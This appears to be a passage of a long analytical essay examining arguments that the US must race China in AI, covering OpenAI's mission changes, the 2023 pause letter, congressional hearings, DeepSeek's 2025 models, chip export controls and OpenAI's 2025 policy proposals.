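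| 2018 | The promise to share openly is gone |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | Build "general-purpose" AI; OpenAI will itself develop and responsibly deploy safe AI, where earlier it would help the world build it |
| 2022 | The AI is now to be one that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity"; nothing about safety or financial return |

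Journalists and critics have paid most attention to the last row, where "safely" disappeared. A tax return is in some respects better evidence than a blog post, because it is dated and signed by an officer, and the tax authorities can compare it with what the organization does. The 2024 return shows that OpenAI had stopped telling the authorities that its mission was to build safe AI without any need for profit.

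The removal of "safely" from the mission sentence in OpenAI's tax return can't prove that OpenAI cared less about safety in 2024 than in 2023. The shorter sentence was already years old. "Planning for AGI and beyond" opened with almost the same words in February 2023, when the returns still included "safely", so someone may have copied the public version into the form. The word had been in that sentence only since the 2022 return, although the returns had mentioned safe AI since 2016. It would be inconsistent to treat its removal as proof of carelessness without also treating its addition as proof of new caution, which few people do. Better evidence would be how much staff and computing OpenAI gave to safety, or which releases it delayed.

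The missing words about financial return matter more because they match something outsiders can check. In a 2023 post, OpenAI cited the cap on its investors' returns and the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests as reasons to trust it. In October 2025 it added a notice to the post saying the information about its structure was out of date.

The 2021 wording of OpenAI's mission matters most to the race argument. The 2016 mission was only to help the world build safe AI, so another laboratory could have fulfilled much of it. From 2021 the mission was for OpenAI to build safe AI itself, so a careful rival's success would no longer have counted, even though the 2018 Charter said it would. The 2024 wording removed that conflict by making the mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. AGI built by anyone can do that, so a laboratory with this mission could in principle let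 another go first.

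## The pause letter, bad actors and Congress, 2023–2024

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted OpenAI's remark of a month earlier that the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit the growth of their computing, and replied, "We agree. That point is now." The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", with a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit, and other AI research could continue. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000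 signatures.

People who discussed the proposal named three different parties who might gain from it.

| Who might gain from a pause | Who raised it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| China | Senator Mike Rounds; Shyam Sankar of Palantir | How far Chinese models trail American ones |
| Unnamed adversaries | Josh Lospinoso of Shift5 | Almost nothing |
| Companies that kept training | The institute itself, as a reason to include everyone | Which companies are running large training jobs |

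### China and the six months

Rounds brought up the letter on 19 April, when a Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses on military uses of AI. He thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). "Near-peer competitors" is Pentagon language for China and Russia. At its existing pace, China could leap ahead during a six-month pause only if it was less than six months behind, and nobody at the hearing estimated the gap. As an example of what other countries were already doing, Rounds mentioned the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, in which he said drones had picked their own targets. The proposed pause would not have affected such weapons, because they don't need a model like GPT-4.

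The institute had already answered this objection in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), writing that six months was too short for others to catch up. It gave no estimate of the gap either. It also admitted that the coordination it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". That would have given its supporters a reason to ask for an extension, so Rounds could fairly have worried about a pause with no clear end.

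Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days", other than that the adversary would have gained an advantage. Asking what a pause would change is a good objection even if there is no rival. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and a former member of the security commission, also doubted that the United States would know how to use the time. Sankar then said that China required its generative models to show socialist characteristics, and that it would be a serious problem if such models became the world's standard. That is a reason to care whose models other countries adopt, but this requirement also burdens Chinese developers, so it is weak evidence that they were about to catch up.

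Matheny thought a verifiable international pause was "close to impossible". But at the same hearing, he asked the government to require companies to report large computing clusters and training runs, and to invest in chips with built-in controls on the training of unsafe models. Officials could use those tools to verify a pause at home, and perhaps one day abroad, so his objection was strong in 2023 but could weaken over time.

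Senator Cory Booker was more absolute at a hearing in May. "There will be no pause," he said, because no body existed to enforce one, CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* reported. That was an odd reason for a legislator to give, since Congress can create such a body and the institute had asked governments to step in.

The institute believed that the laboratories would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public promise by all of them to pause would relieve that pressure. A careful company that paused alone would help a careless one. This is close to Anthropic's reason for building frontier models, but the institute used it to argue that all the laboratories should stop at the same time.

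### Adversaries without a name

Lospinoso, who ran the defense-technology company Shift5, told Rounds that during a pause "our adversaries would continue development". He had named China in his opening statement, but here he named nobody. Others at the hearing spoke of cyber criminals, "malicious actors" and "bad actors". These adversaries differ greatly in what they can do, and a speaker who groups them can suggest a threat that combines the malice of one with the resources of another.

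The argument is hardest to refute when it names no particular adversary. If Chinese models turn out to be poor, someone who warned about "adversaries" can say he meant a different one, while someone who warned about China has to explain why. The claim is also partly true, since some criminals will always ignore an agreement, and listeners who accept this may not notice that it doesn't settle whether to pause. The letter concerned only models more powerful than GPT-4, which the institute said a "very small pool of actors" could build, so the pause would not have applied to criminals who couldn't train one.

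A gang could still get a model from someone else. Matheny said that AI that designs cyberweapons and bioweapons kept him up at night, and that the most likely source was a model "stolen from the United States" or built with American chips and equipment. If he was right, training better models faster gives attackers better models to steal. He thought the strongest argument for a pause was that the laboratories needed time to improve their security. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in 2019, when it delayed releasing GPT-2 because of possible misuse.

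Supporters of faster AI development reply, with good reason, that the people who protect computers and hospitals need the best models before attackers get them. Lospinoso made a version of this argument about American weapons, which contain dozens or even hundreds of small computers built with little thought for security. He said the Pentagon would never be able to secure them without AI.

Whether this supports faster development depends on several dates. Suppose a laboratory finishes a dangerous new model in month F and gives it to defenders at once, and that they need d months to find and fix weaknesses with it. Attackers get the same model s months after F, by theft, purchase or download, unless they build their own first, in month B. The defenders finish in time only if

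F + d ≤ F + s and F + d ≤ B.

F cancels out of the first condition, which becomes d ≤ s. If attackers can steal a model faster than defenders can use it, building AI faster will not help. The table assumes that defenders need nine months and that attackers could build their own model in month 36.

| Laboratory finishes (F) | Months until attackers get it (s) | Attackers have a model | Defenders finish | Months exposed |
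|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 18 | 21 | 3 |
| 24 | 12 | 36 | 33 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 21 | 0 |
| 30 | 12 | 36 | 39 | 3 |

Finishing a year earlier changes nothing in the first four rows, where better security closes the gap. Speed helps only in the last row, because the attackers there are just six months from building the model themselves. Finishing by month 27 would remove that danger. But an attacker six months behind the world's best laboratory is a government or a large company, not a gang, and outsiders can estimate how far behind those are. So anyone who uses this case to argue for a faster laboratory should be able to name the bad actor.

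The witnesses' testimony also suggests that the Pentagon's problem in 2023 was a long delay in putting existing AI to use. Lospinoso said that major weapons systems were "not AI ready" and that the military struggled to get even simple data out of them. Sankar complained that nobody could use a leading language model on a secret network, and that he could give the insurer AIG more advanced AI than he could give the Army. A pause on training would not have taken away anything these defenders could use. They needed faster purchasing and better data, which Sankar and Lospinoso also asked for, and the military could have worked on both during a pause.

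### From misuse in general to China

Matheny's testimony is a small example of how talk of unnamed bad actors became talk of China. He listed measures to "prevent bad actors from having access" to advanced AI, starting with export controls on chips. Some of the others, such as requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities, would work against any buyer. But the existing export controls were aimed mainly at China, and a few minutes later he praised them for delaying it.

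The technology analyst Paul Triolo describes the same change on a larger scale in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Researchers worried about AI safety had proposed controlling AI through computing hardware, since chips are easier to track than software. In Triolo's account, their concern in 2021 and 2022 was misuse of advanced AI in general, but it then narrowed to China. They came to fear that the Chinese government might misuse AI and, if it reached AGI first, gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. This concern fitted another idea popular in Washington, that the United States should exploit technologies that only it and its allies could supply. The export controls of October 2022 combined the two. Triolo thinks the original worry about terrorists was reasonable, but that applying hardware controls to China was a mistake because it made a shared system of AI safety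 rules much harder to build.

Triolo's account is plausible for the researchers but fits Washington as a whole less well. Schmidt, Zuckerberg and the security commission had all warned about China before 2022, and they did not start from a worry about terrorists. Perhaps the researchers, who had a general fear of bad actors, joined a larger group that already feared China in particular. Triolo's best example is Dario Amodei, who warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes" but by 2024 wanted the democracies to win that race. Triolo does not show what changed Amodei's mind, and his claim that the fear narrowed to China is an interpretation, not based on a count of documents or speeches.

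### Andreessen and the greatest risk

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the boldest version of the China argument in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023. He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). He dismissed the fear that AI might decide to kill people, arguing that a machine has no goals and is no more likely to turn on its owner than a toaster is. He wrote that the "single greatest risk" was that China, rather than the West, would achieve global dominance in AI. As Wladawsky-Berger (2023) summarizes it, Andreessen believed that China saw AI as a tool for controlling its population and meant to spread that use across the world. He concluded that the West should pursue AI with "maximum force and speed".

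Andreessen was more specific than most about how the harm would spread, pointing to Chinese 5G networks, Beijing's Belt and Road loans for infrastructure abroad, and apps such as TikTok. None of these channels requires China to have the best AI. A government that already uses Chinese telephone equipment, for example, can buy a mediocre surveillance system to go with it. Competing loans, cheaper equipment or restrictions on the apps would address the danger more directly than faster model development at home.

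He also thought haste would cause very little harm from accidents, which is r in the earlier formula pL − r. Someone who sets r near zero should favor speed even if slowing down is unlikely to lose the lead, so learning that China was years behind would hardly change their advice. Most of the disagreement between Andreessen and the pause letter's signers was about r, so evidence about China could not have settled it.

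In a later manifesto, Andreessen gave a second reason for building AI quickly. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI would find cures and help with problems such as nuclear fusion (quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*). This reason could well be the more important one if he is right about medicine, and he would probably have kept recommending speed because of it even if China had dropped out of the race.

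### What senators heard

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Rachel Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme and wrote memos on which beliefs about AI the speakers shared. She found that speakers agreed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it to serve American values and interests. She calls the third belief AI nationalism.

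Leach counts a wide range of statements as AI nationalism. Senator Chris Coons worried that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthened open societies. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, said security concerns had to be balanced against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media, cautioned senators against copying China's state-driven style of regulation and favored a market-driven American one, though he agreed that "something needs to be done". Leach also includes IBM's request for narrow rules that would not hinder innovation, and Altman's plea to spare small companies and open-source developers.

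Only some of these are arguments about a race with a rival. Coons and Dally were concerned about a rival's success. Gupta used China as an example of bad regulation. Rounds had used it in nearly the opposite way a year earlier, when he described competitors as less troubled by the ethics of AI and therefore likely to press on. Both men may have been right, because China can be lax about safety and strict about politics at the same time. But a senator who listened to both would have heard two opposing reasons for America to regulate lightly, one that China did not restrain its AI and the other that it did. IBM and Altman did not name a foreign rival in the remarks quoted here.

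Leach's study is useful as a collection of arguments but much weaker as a measure of how common they were. She gives no counts and reports no second reader who checked her coding. She was also looking for beliefs that industry had shaped, so it is not surprising that she found them. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 names, with eight in the technology industry alone and three in both industry and research. That is a large share, but not large enough to justify the word "overwhelmingly" in her abstract.

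She argues that AI nationalism closes off criticism. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, is a partial counterexample, because he saw a possible race with China and still wanted regulation. On the day of the first hearing he told NPR (2023) that the United States was "potentially involved in an AI race with China", and he worried that the military was adopting AI too slowly. In his opening statement that day, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he called for mandatory testing, legal liability and bans on some uses, and said that "sensible safeguards are not in opposition to innovation". At the second hearing, however, he compared AI to a gold rush with no law enforcement and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

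Altman, the star witness at the first hearing, testified again in May 2025 at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", where he and three other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*).

### China against a state safety bill

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test their powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". For that to happen, the tests would have to delay American models for longer than China's models trailed them, or lead developers to stop building. The quoted slogan includes no estimate of the delay or of China's lag. If China was nine months behind and testing took one month,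 for example, the United States would still lead by eight months.

Besides warning about China, the bill's opponents relied heavily on economic arguments about innovation, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece critical of the industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The warning about China may therefore have made little difference.

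The American Edge Project, an advocacy group, tried to influence the national debate. According to Responsible Statecraft, Meta spent over $85 million funding the group, which ran advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation". That label could apply to any rule that costs an American company money. Meanwhile, Meta was publishing its Llama models, and users removed the safety restrictions from one release within days. In the terms used above, publishing a model makes s zero. Zuckerberg argued that China would steal the models anyway, but this argument does not apply to a criminal who can download a model but could never have stolen it from Meta.

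Andreessen has said that policymakers in Washington start out in favor of regulating AI, but move to "we need to beat the Chinese" once he mentions China. That is only his impression, but he had no obvious reason to invent it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republicans would not support significant AI regulation, because they wanted to preserve American dominance in technology. Helen Toner, who had warned of zero-sum thinking in 2018 and testified at the last of the six hearings, objected that a "groundless sense of anxiety" about China should not decide how America regulated AI.

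### Aschenbrenner and the Manhattan Project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He argued that AGI would determine which countries held power, that the Chinese Communist Party would realize this, and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". According to Transformer, he called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy supply so that the United States would win.

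By saying that China would wake up, Aschenbrenner admitted that it had not yet done so. His case for hurrying therefore rested on a forecast, and China's apparent lack of interest in 2024 was no evidence against it. Such a forecast is legitimate, but it needs a date, because otherwise no number of quiet years could prove it wrong. A trillion-dollar American program, announced as a way to beat China, is also one of the things most likely to wake Beijing up. Aschenbrenner could answer that China would notice sooner or later and that the United States should use the time it had. This is the best argument for an early start, and it depends on whether starting early would give the United States a longer lead than it would have had if it had not alarmed China.

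Shortly after publishing, he launched a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He would profit if people followed his advice, but someone who sincerely believed his prediction would also invest in it.

That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It called for long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and priority for the project in obtaining supplies. The recommendation defined AGI and listed steps for the government to take, but offered no evidence that Beijing had an AGI program of its own. Seven years earlier, Altman had reportedly told intelligence officials that China had such a project and never produced proof.

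There was more public evidence of ambitious Chinese companies than of a state program to build AGI. The heads of several Chinese AI firms, including Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing AGI, and the commission's defenders could reasonably cite them. But Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. China's later AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national strategy, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" toward AGI.

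As with the 2017 plan, what public documents leave out is only weak evidence of what the Chinese government is doing, but chips are harder to hide. A crash program to build AGI would need an enormous number of them in a few places under central control, and Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to concentrate its computing in this way.

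## DeepSeek's models of 2025: one event, opposite conclusions

Two months after the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, there was public evidence of a very capable Chinese laboratory, though not of a state program. DeepSeek, a young company backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released the language model V3 in December 2024 and a second, R1, on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. A week later its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

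Within days, Americans were citing R1 as a reason to regulate AI less, to restrict chip sales more, to stop restricting them, to publish more American models, and to cut off Chinese AI altogether. Some of these conclusions are compatible.

### What the models did and what they cost

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, which saves a lot of computing. In DeepSeek's own tests, it roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models, though it was slightly behind Sonnet in software engineering. R1 added a second stage of training that taught the model by trial and error to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 the previous September. Ball (2025) wrote in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that R1 was the first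 to match o1 publicly. Both DeepSeek models were open-weight.

The famous cost figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours that Nvidia's H800 chips spent on training by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage of training V3 | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion pieces of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
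| Teaching it to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This figure covers one successful training run. DeepSeek wrote that it leaves out earlier research and experiments, and it doesn't include salaries. It also treats the chips as rented, although DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published a week after R1 came out, Amodei cited reports that the company had about 50,000 chips of that generation, worth roughly $1 billion. At that price per chip, the cluster alone would have cost about $41 million, or about seven times the figure for the training run.

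Reporters often attached the figure to R1, but it describes V3. Amodei thought that turning V3 into R1 had probably been very cheap.

Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total. Amodei made a fairer comparison, with the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was "a few $10M's." He argued that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be somewhat worse than the American models, which accounted for another factor of two in cost. It would therefore be normal for a Chinese model to cost an eighth as much as year-old American ones, and V3 would beat the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million.

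Amodei's verdict depends heavily on the fourfold guess. In 2020 his own team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate the normal saving is about 3.4-fold, and V3 beats the trend if the American model it is compared with cost more than $19 million. The older estimate left out better hardware and is probably out of date, so Amodei may well be right. But he competes with DeepSeek, and he estimated the trend after seeing the result.

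### The chips and the copying

Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers after the first export controls of October 2022, according to DT Next's *Did US tech control failure spur China’s AI leap?*. The H800 matched the performance of the banned H100. The Wire China reports that the Commerce Department noticed the mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. DeepSeek could therefore have bought its training chips legally, and Amodei thought it probably had.

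It was less clear what other chips DeepSeek had. According to the reports Amodei relied on, it also had some H20s, a weaker chip that was still legal, and some H100s, which must have been smuggled. Nvidia told reporters that DeepSeek's work used computing that was "fully export control compliant". The two accounts conflict only if DeepSeek trained on the H100s.

There were also reports that DeepSeek had trained its models on the answers of Western ones, a practice called distillation. Amodei took no position on these reports. If they were true, DeepSeek was less able to reach the frontier on its own than its test scores suggest. But distillation is also a problem for people who want America to go faster, because each better model that American companies sell gives trailing companies better answers to train on.

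### The reactions

On Monday, 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, wiping out some $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss on record (Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*). Investors reasoned that if a good model needed so few chips, companies would buy fewer of them. They were guessing about demand for chips, not about who was ahead. Amodei found their reasoning baffling, since laboratories had always used cheaper training to build better models for the same money. V3, which he considered the real innovation, had been public for a month without a comparable reaction, so the timing of the political response depended more on the news than on the evidence.

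Trump told House Republicans that day that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industries, which needed to be "laser-focused" on winning. He also called cheaper methods "a positive", because Americans could perhaps get the same result without "spending billions and billions". This was an unusual response, since most people who talk about a race treat a rival's success as a loss, but a published method can benefit everyone. On the same day, he threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on chips from Taiwan, which would have made American data centers much more expensive. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, said that the tariffs and the drive to build AI were "in clear tension" (quoted in Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*).

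Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before (Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Two Chinese professors had said the same of AlphaGo's victory in 2016. The comparison fits in a way he probably did not intend, because Sputnik was a real achievement but the Soviet missile lead that Americans feared in the following years did not exist.

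A few days after Andreessen's post, which did not recommend a policy, his partner Alex Rampell recommended open models and light regulation. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) wrote that an open Chinese model had shown how counterproductive Joe Biden's AI policy was.

Senator Josh Hawley drew nearly the opposite lesson. On 29 January he introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which would ban AI imports from China and AI exports to it. The bill would also stop American companies from investing in Chinese AI research, Han reported in the South China Morning Post. Hawley argued that the money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States", according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). An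 import ban would have done little to slow DeepSeek and could have kept Americans from using the methods that Rampell called a gift.

The table compares these readings with others that the rest of this section examines.

| Speaker | Earlier position | What R1 showed | Policy | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | American dominance in AI; large private investment | Industry must compete harder, though cheap methods are good | None specified | No |
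| Andreessen and Rampell | Maximum speed, light regulation | A Sputnik moment; Biden's policy had backfired | Open models, light regulation | No |
| David Sacks, White House AI czar | Served a president who had just repealed Biden's AI order | The race is very competitive | The repeal was right | No |
| Amodei | Strict chip controls, a lead for democracies | China is a serious competitor; costs are falling as expected | Stricter chip controls | No |
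| Altman | Democracies must lead; OpenAI keeps its models closed | OpenAI's lead will shrink | Earlier releases; reconsider open models | Yes, on openness |
| Critics of chip controls | Varied | Scarcity made Chinese engineers inventive | Narrower controls or none | Unclear |
| Hawley | Critic of China and of big technology companies | American money and data strengthen an adversary | Cut AI ties | No |

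Altman is the clearest case of a change. He said on Reddit on 31 January that OpenAI would make better models than DeepSeek's, but "we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years" (Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*). Most people who warn about a rival never say how much they have revised their estimate, but Altman at least gave the direction. He also said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing its models, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not their highest priority (Willison (2025)). R1 was not his only reason to reconsider. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted open models for their flexibility and transparency, and that OpenAI's closed approach was harder to justify as its competitors caught up.

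He did not change his mind about speed. On the day of the sell-off, he announced that OpenAI would bring some releases forward in response to DeepSeek. Anthropic's critics had worried in 2023 that one laboratory's release would hurry another's in this way. Releasing a finished model sooner is also a doubtful way to protect a national lead, because it doesn't improve the model and it lets competitors start learning from the model's answers earlier.

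### Who had expected it?

People who already thought China was close behind had little reason to be surprised. In the last week of Biden's presidency, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States was only six to 18 months ahead, according to WFIN's *DeepSeek fallout*. Amodei judged that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, which is within that range. R1 followed the first version of o1 by four months, which is slightly below it. Someone who thought China was three years behind should have revised their estimate a great deal, whereas Sullivan's needed only a small change.

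Amodei attributed R1's short delay to how new the second stage of training was. A small amount of money still bought large gains, so for a while several companies could make good reasoning models. He expected this to end quickly as everyone spent more. His prediction would be wrong if Chinese laboratories were still keeping up a year or two later.

Sacks's conclusion relied least on the evidence. "DeepSeek R1 shows that the AI race will be very competitive," he wrote, and added that Trump had been right to repeal Biden's order, which "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same" (the second part as quoted by Transformer). Trump had repealed the order on the day R1 came out, a week before the sell-off, so R1 cannot have been his reason. R1 also does little to justify the repeal in hindsight. American companies built o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet while the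 order was in force, and R1 was at best level with them. To blame the order, Sacks would need to show that they would have done even better without it. The order mainly required laboratories to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government, which takes some staff time but is unlikely to delay them by months.

Sacks also argued that America should deregulate because China, he implied, did not restrain its own companies. Meyer points out, however, that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI. In the same week, Rampell reached the same conclusion from the opposite premise. He wrote that Beijing's "regulatory overreach" had helped to cut the number of new start-ups from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024, and that America should preserve its advantage by regulating lightly. DeepSeek is an awkward example for Rampell, because it had flourished under the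 system he blamed.

### Did R1 show that the chip controls had failed?

The critics of export controls had a stronger argument than Sacks did. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers who were short of chips had learned to use them more efficiently. John Villasenor, an engineering professor, made the same argument in a news story republished by Egypt Independent. The economist Eichengreen (2025) compared today's controls to those that kept France from getting the latest American computers for its hydrogen bomb. France used slightly older computers and tested the bomb in August 1968. Eichengreen thought the earlier controls had only briefly delayed the inevitable, and he called DeepSeek a "data point" suggesting that today's would do no better.

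Some technical evidence supports the critics. Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800s to satisfy the 2022 rules, and DeepSeek, apparently in response, put a lot of work into keeping its chips busy while data moved between them. But American companies with plenty of chips were also cutting costs quickly. OpenAI, for example, reported that its price for a given amount of text fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024.

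The controls backfired only if China is also further ahead than it would have been with all the chips it wanted. That is hard to believe, because DeepSeek said access to chips was its biggest bottleneck, according to Meyer. Eichengreen's argument is more modest and easier to accept, but a brief delay could still matter a great deal to someone like Amodei, who thought 2026 and 2027 would be the decisive years.

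R1 was in any case a poor test of the controls as they stood in 2025, since DeepSeek had trained on chips that the rules of 2022 allowed. Suppose an analyst gives a 0.4 chance that the current controls are failing. A model like R1 would appear with probability 0.5 if they are, and with probability 0.4 if they are sound but too recent to have had much effect. The analyst should then move only to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.24) ≈ 0.45.

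Several defenders of the export controls responded. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued that the efficiency gains did not mean the controls had backfired. The Wire China's commentary estimated that if the Commerce Department had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have about a seventh of the H100's computing performance. Sam Bresnick of CSET said that the controls had so far cut China's capacity to train models by only 10 to 15 percent, and might need another year or two to have their full effect.

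Amodei went further and wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the export controls "even more existentially important". He reasoned that very powerful AI would need millions of chips, so the outcome depended on whether China could get that many in 2026 or 2027. If it could, there would be two AI superpowers, and China might gain a military advantage by directing more of its talent and industry to weapons. Otherwise, America and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time. He thought a few tens of thousands of chips could be smuggled, but that nobody could hide purchases of $100 billion.

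This position is coherent, and others can check its dates and numbers. But Amodei also claimed that DeepSeek's mixed stock of chips "shows that the export controls are actually working", because otherwise the company would have had only H100s. In the same essay he wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American laboratories. If so, the controls had changed which chips it owned without much reducing what it could do with them. The evidence is consistent with the controls working later, but it doesn't show that they were already working.

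He could also have said what result would have reduced his support for the controls. If a strong Chinese model makes them more important, a weak one should make them less important, or at least suggest that they are already strict enough.

Several of the readings could be true at once. Cheap methods may be good for everyone, as Trump said, and it may also be true that OpenAI's lead is shrinking, that the 2022 rules were leaky, and that stricter ones are now worthwhile. The readings do conflict over whether scarcity helped DeepSeek or held it back, and whether Americans should learn from Chinese AI or shut it out.

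### OpenAI's five requests

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", the date in the State Council's 2017 plan. It said DeepSeek's R1 was noteworthy as a "gauge" of the competition rather than for its abilities, which were at best on par with those of several American models. From this it concluded that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

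Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document and found that OpenAI had cited the country in support of every proposal.

| Request | How OpenAI brought in China | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws for companies that work with the federal government voluntarily | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies | The laws would cost American laboratories a meaningful part of their lead |
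| Keep advanced chips from China but sell freely to more countries | Other countries may build on Chinese AI instead | They would switch if American rules stayed as they were |
| Protect training on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use such work whatever the law says | American companies could not buy licenses or do without it |
| Public financing and faster permits for data centers and power | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by Beijing | The same investors would accept those projects |
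| Faster government purchases of AI | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and army | Slow purchasing affects who leads |

R1 could not have been the original reason for most of these proposals. OpenAI wrote that it had derived them from its Economic Blueprint, which it first published a week before R1 came out. In his July 2024 op-ed, Altman had written that continued American leadership was "far from guaranteed", and OpenAI used the same phrase in March 2025, this time with DeepSeek as the evidence. OpenAI could reasonably add DeepSeek to its existing argument, but it would probably have sent the White House the same proposals if DeepSeek had never released anything.

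OpenAI made its boldest claim about copyright, the one area where it said it had updated its proposals. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work, it said, "the race for AI is effectively over", and America would have lost. OpenAI was then defending itself in court against publishers and authors, and by this argument a ruling in their favor would also be a victory for Beijing. But if OpenAI had lost in court, the data would still have been available, and OpenAI would have had to pay for some of it, a cost to weigh against others. The claim also implies that the case for racing would end if the courts rejected fair use, yet it is hard to imagine OpenAI stopping then.

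The request about state laws has a similar gap. OpenAI cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year, but most bills never become law, and it did not estimate how many months the bills likely to pass would delay AI development. R1 might also count against the request for data centers, since DeepSeek had done so much with so few chips. OpenAI answered that lower prices lead people to use far more AI. This is plausible, and it means OpenAI would have asked for data centers whether computing became cheaper or more expensive.

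Some of OpenAI's proposals are good regardless of what China does. OpenAI wrote that federal security approval for an AI tool takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers, and that a new power line can take ten years or more. It was also right to warn against running critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models, because Chinese law can compel the company to hand over users' data.

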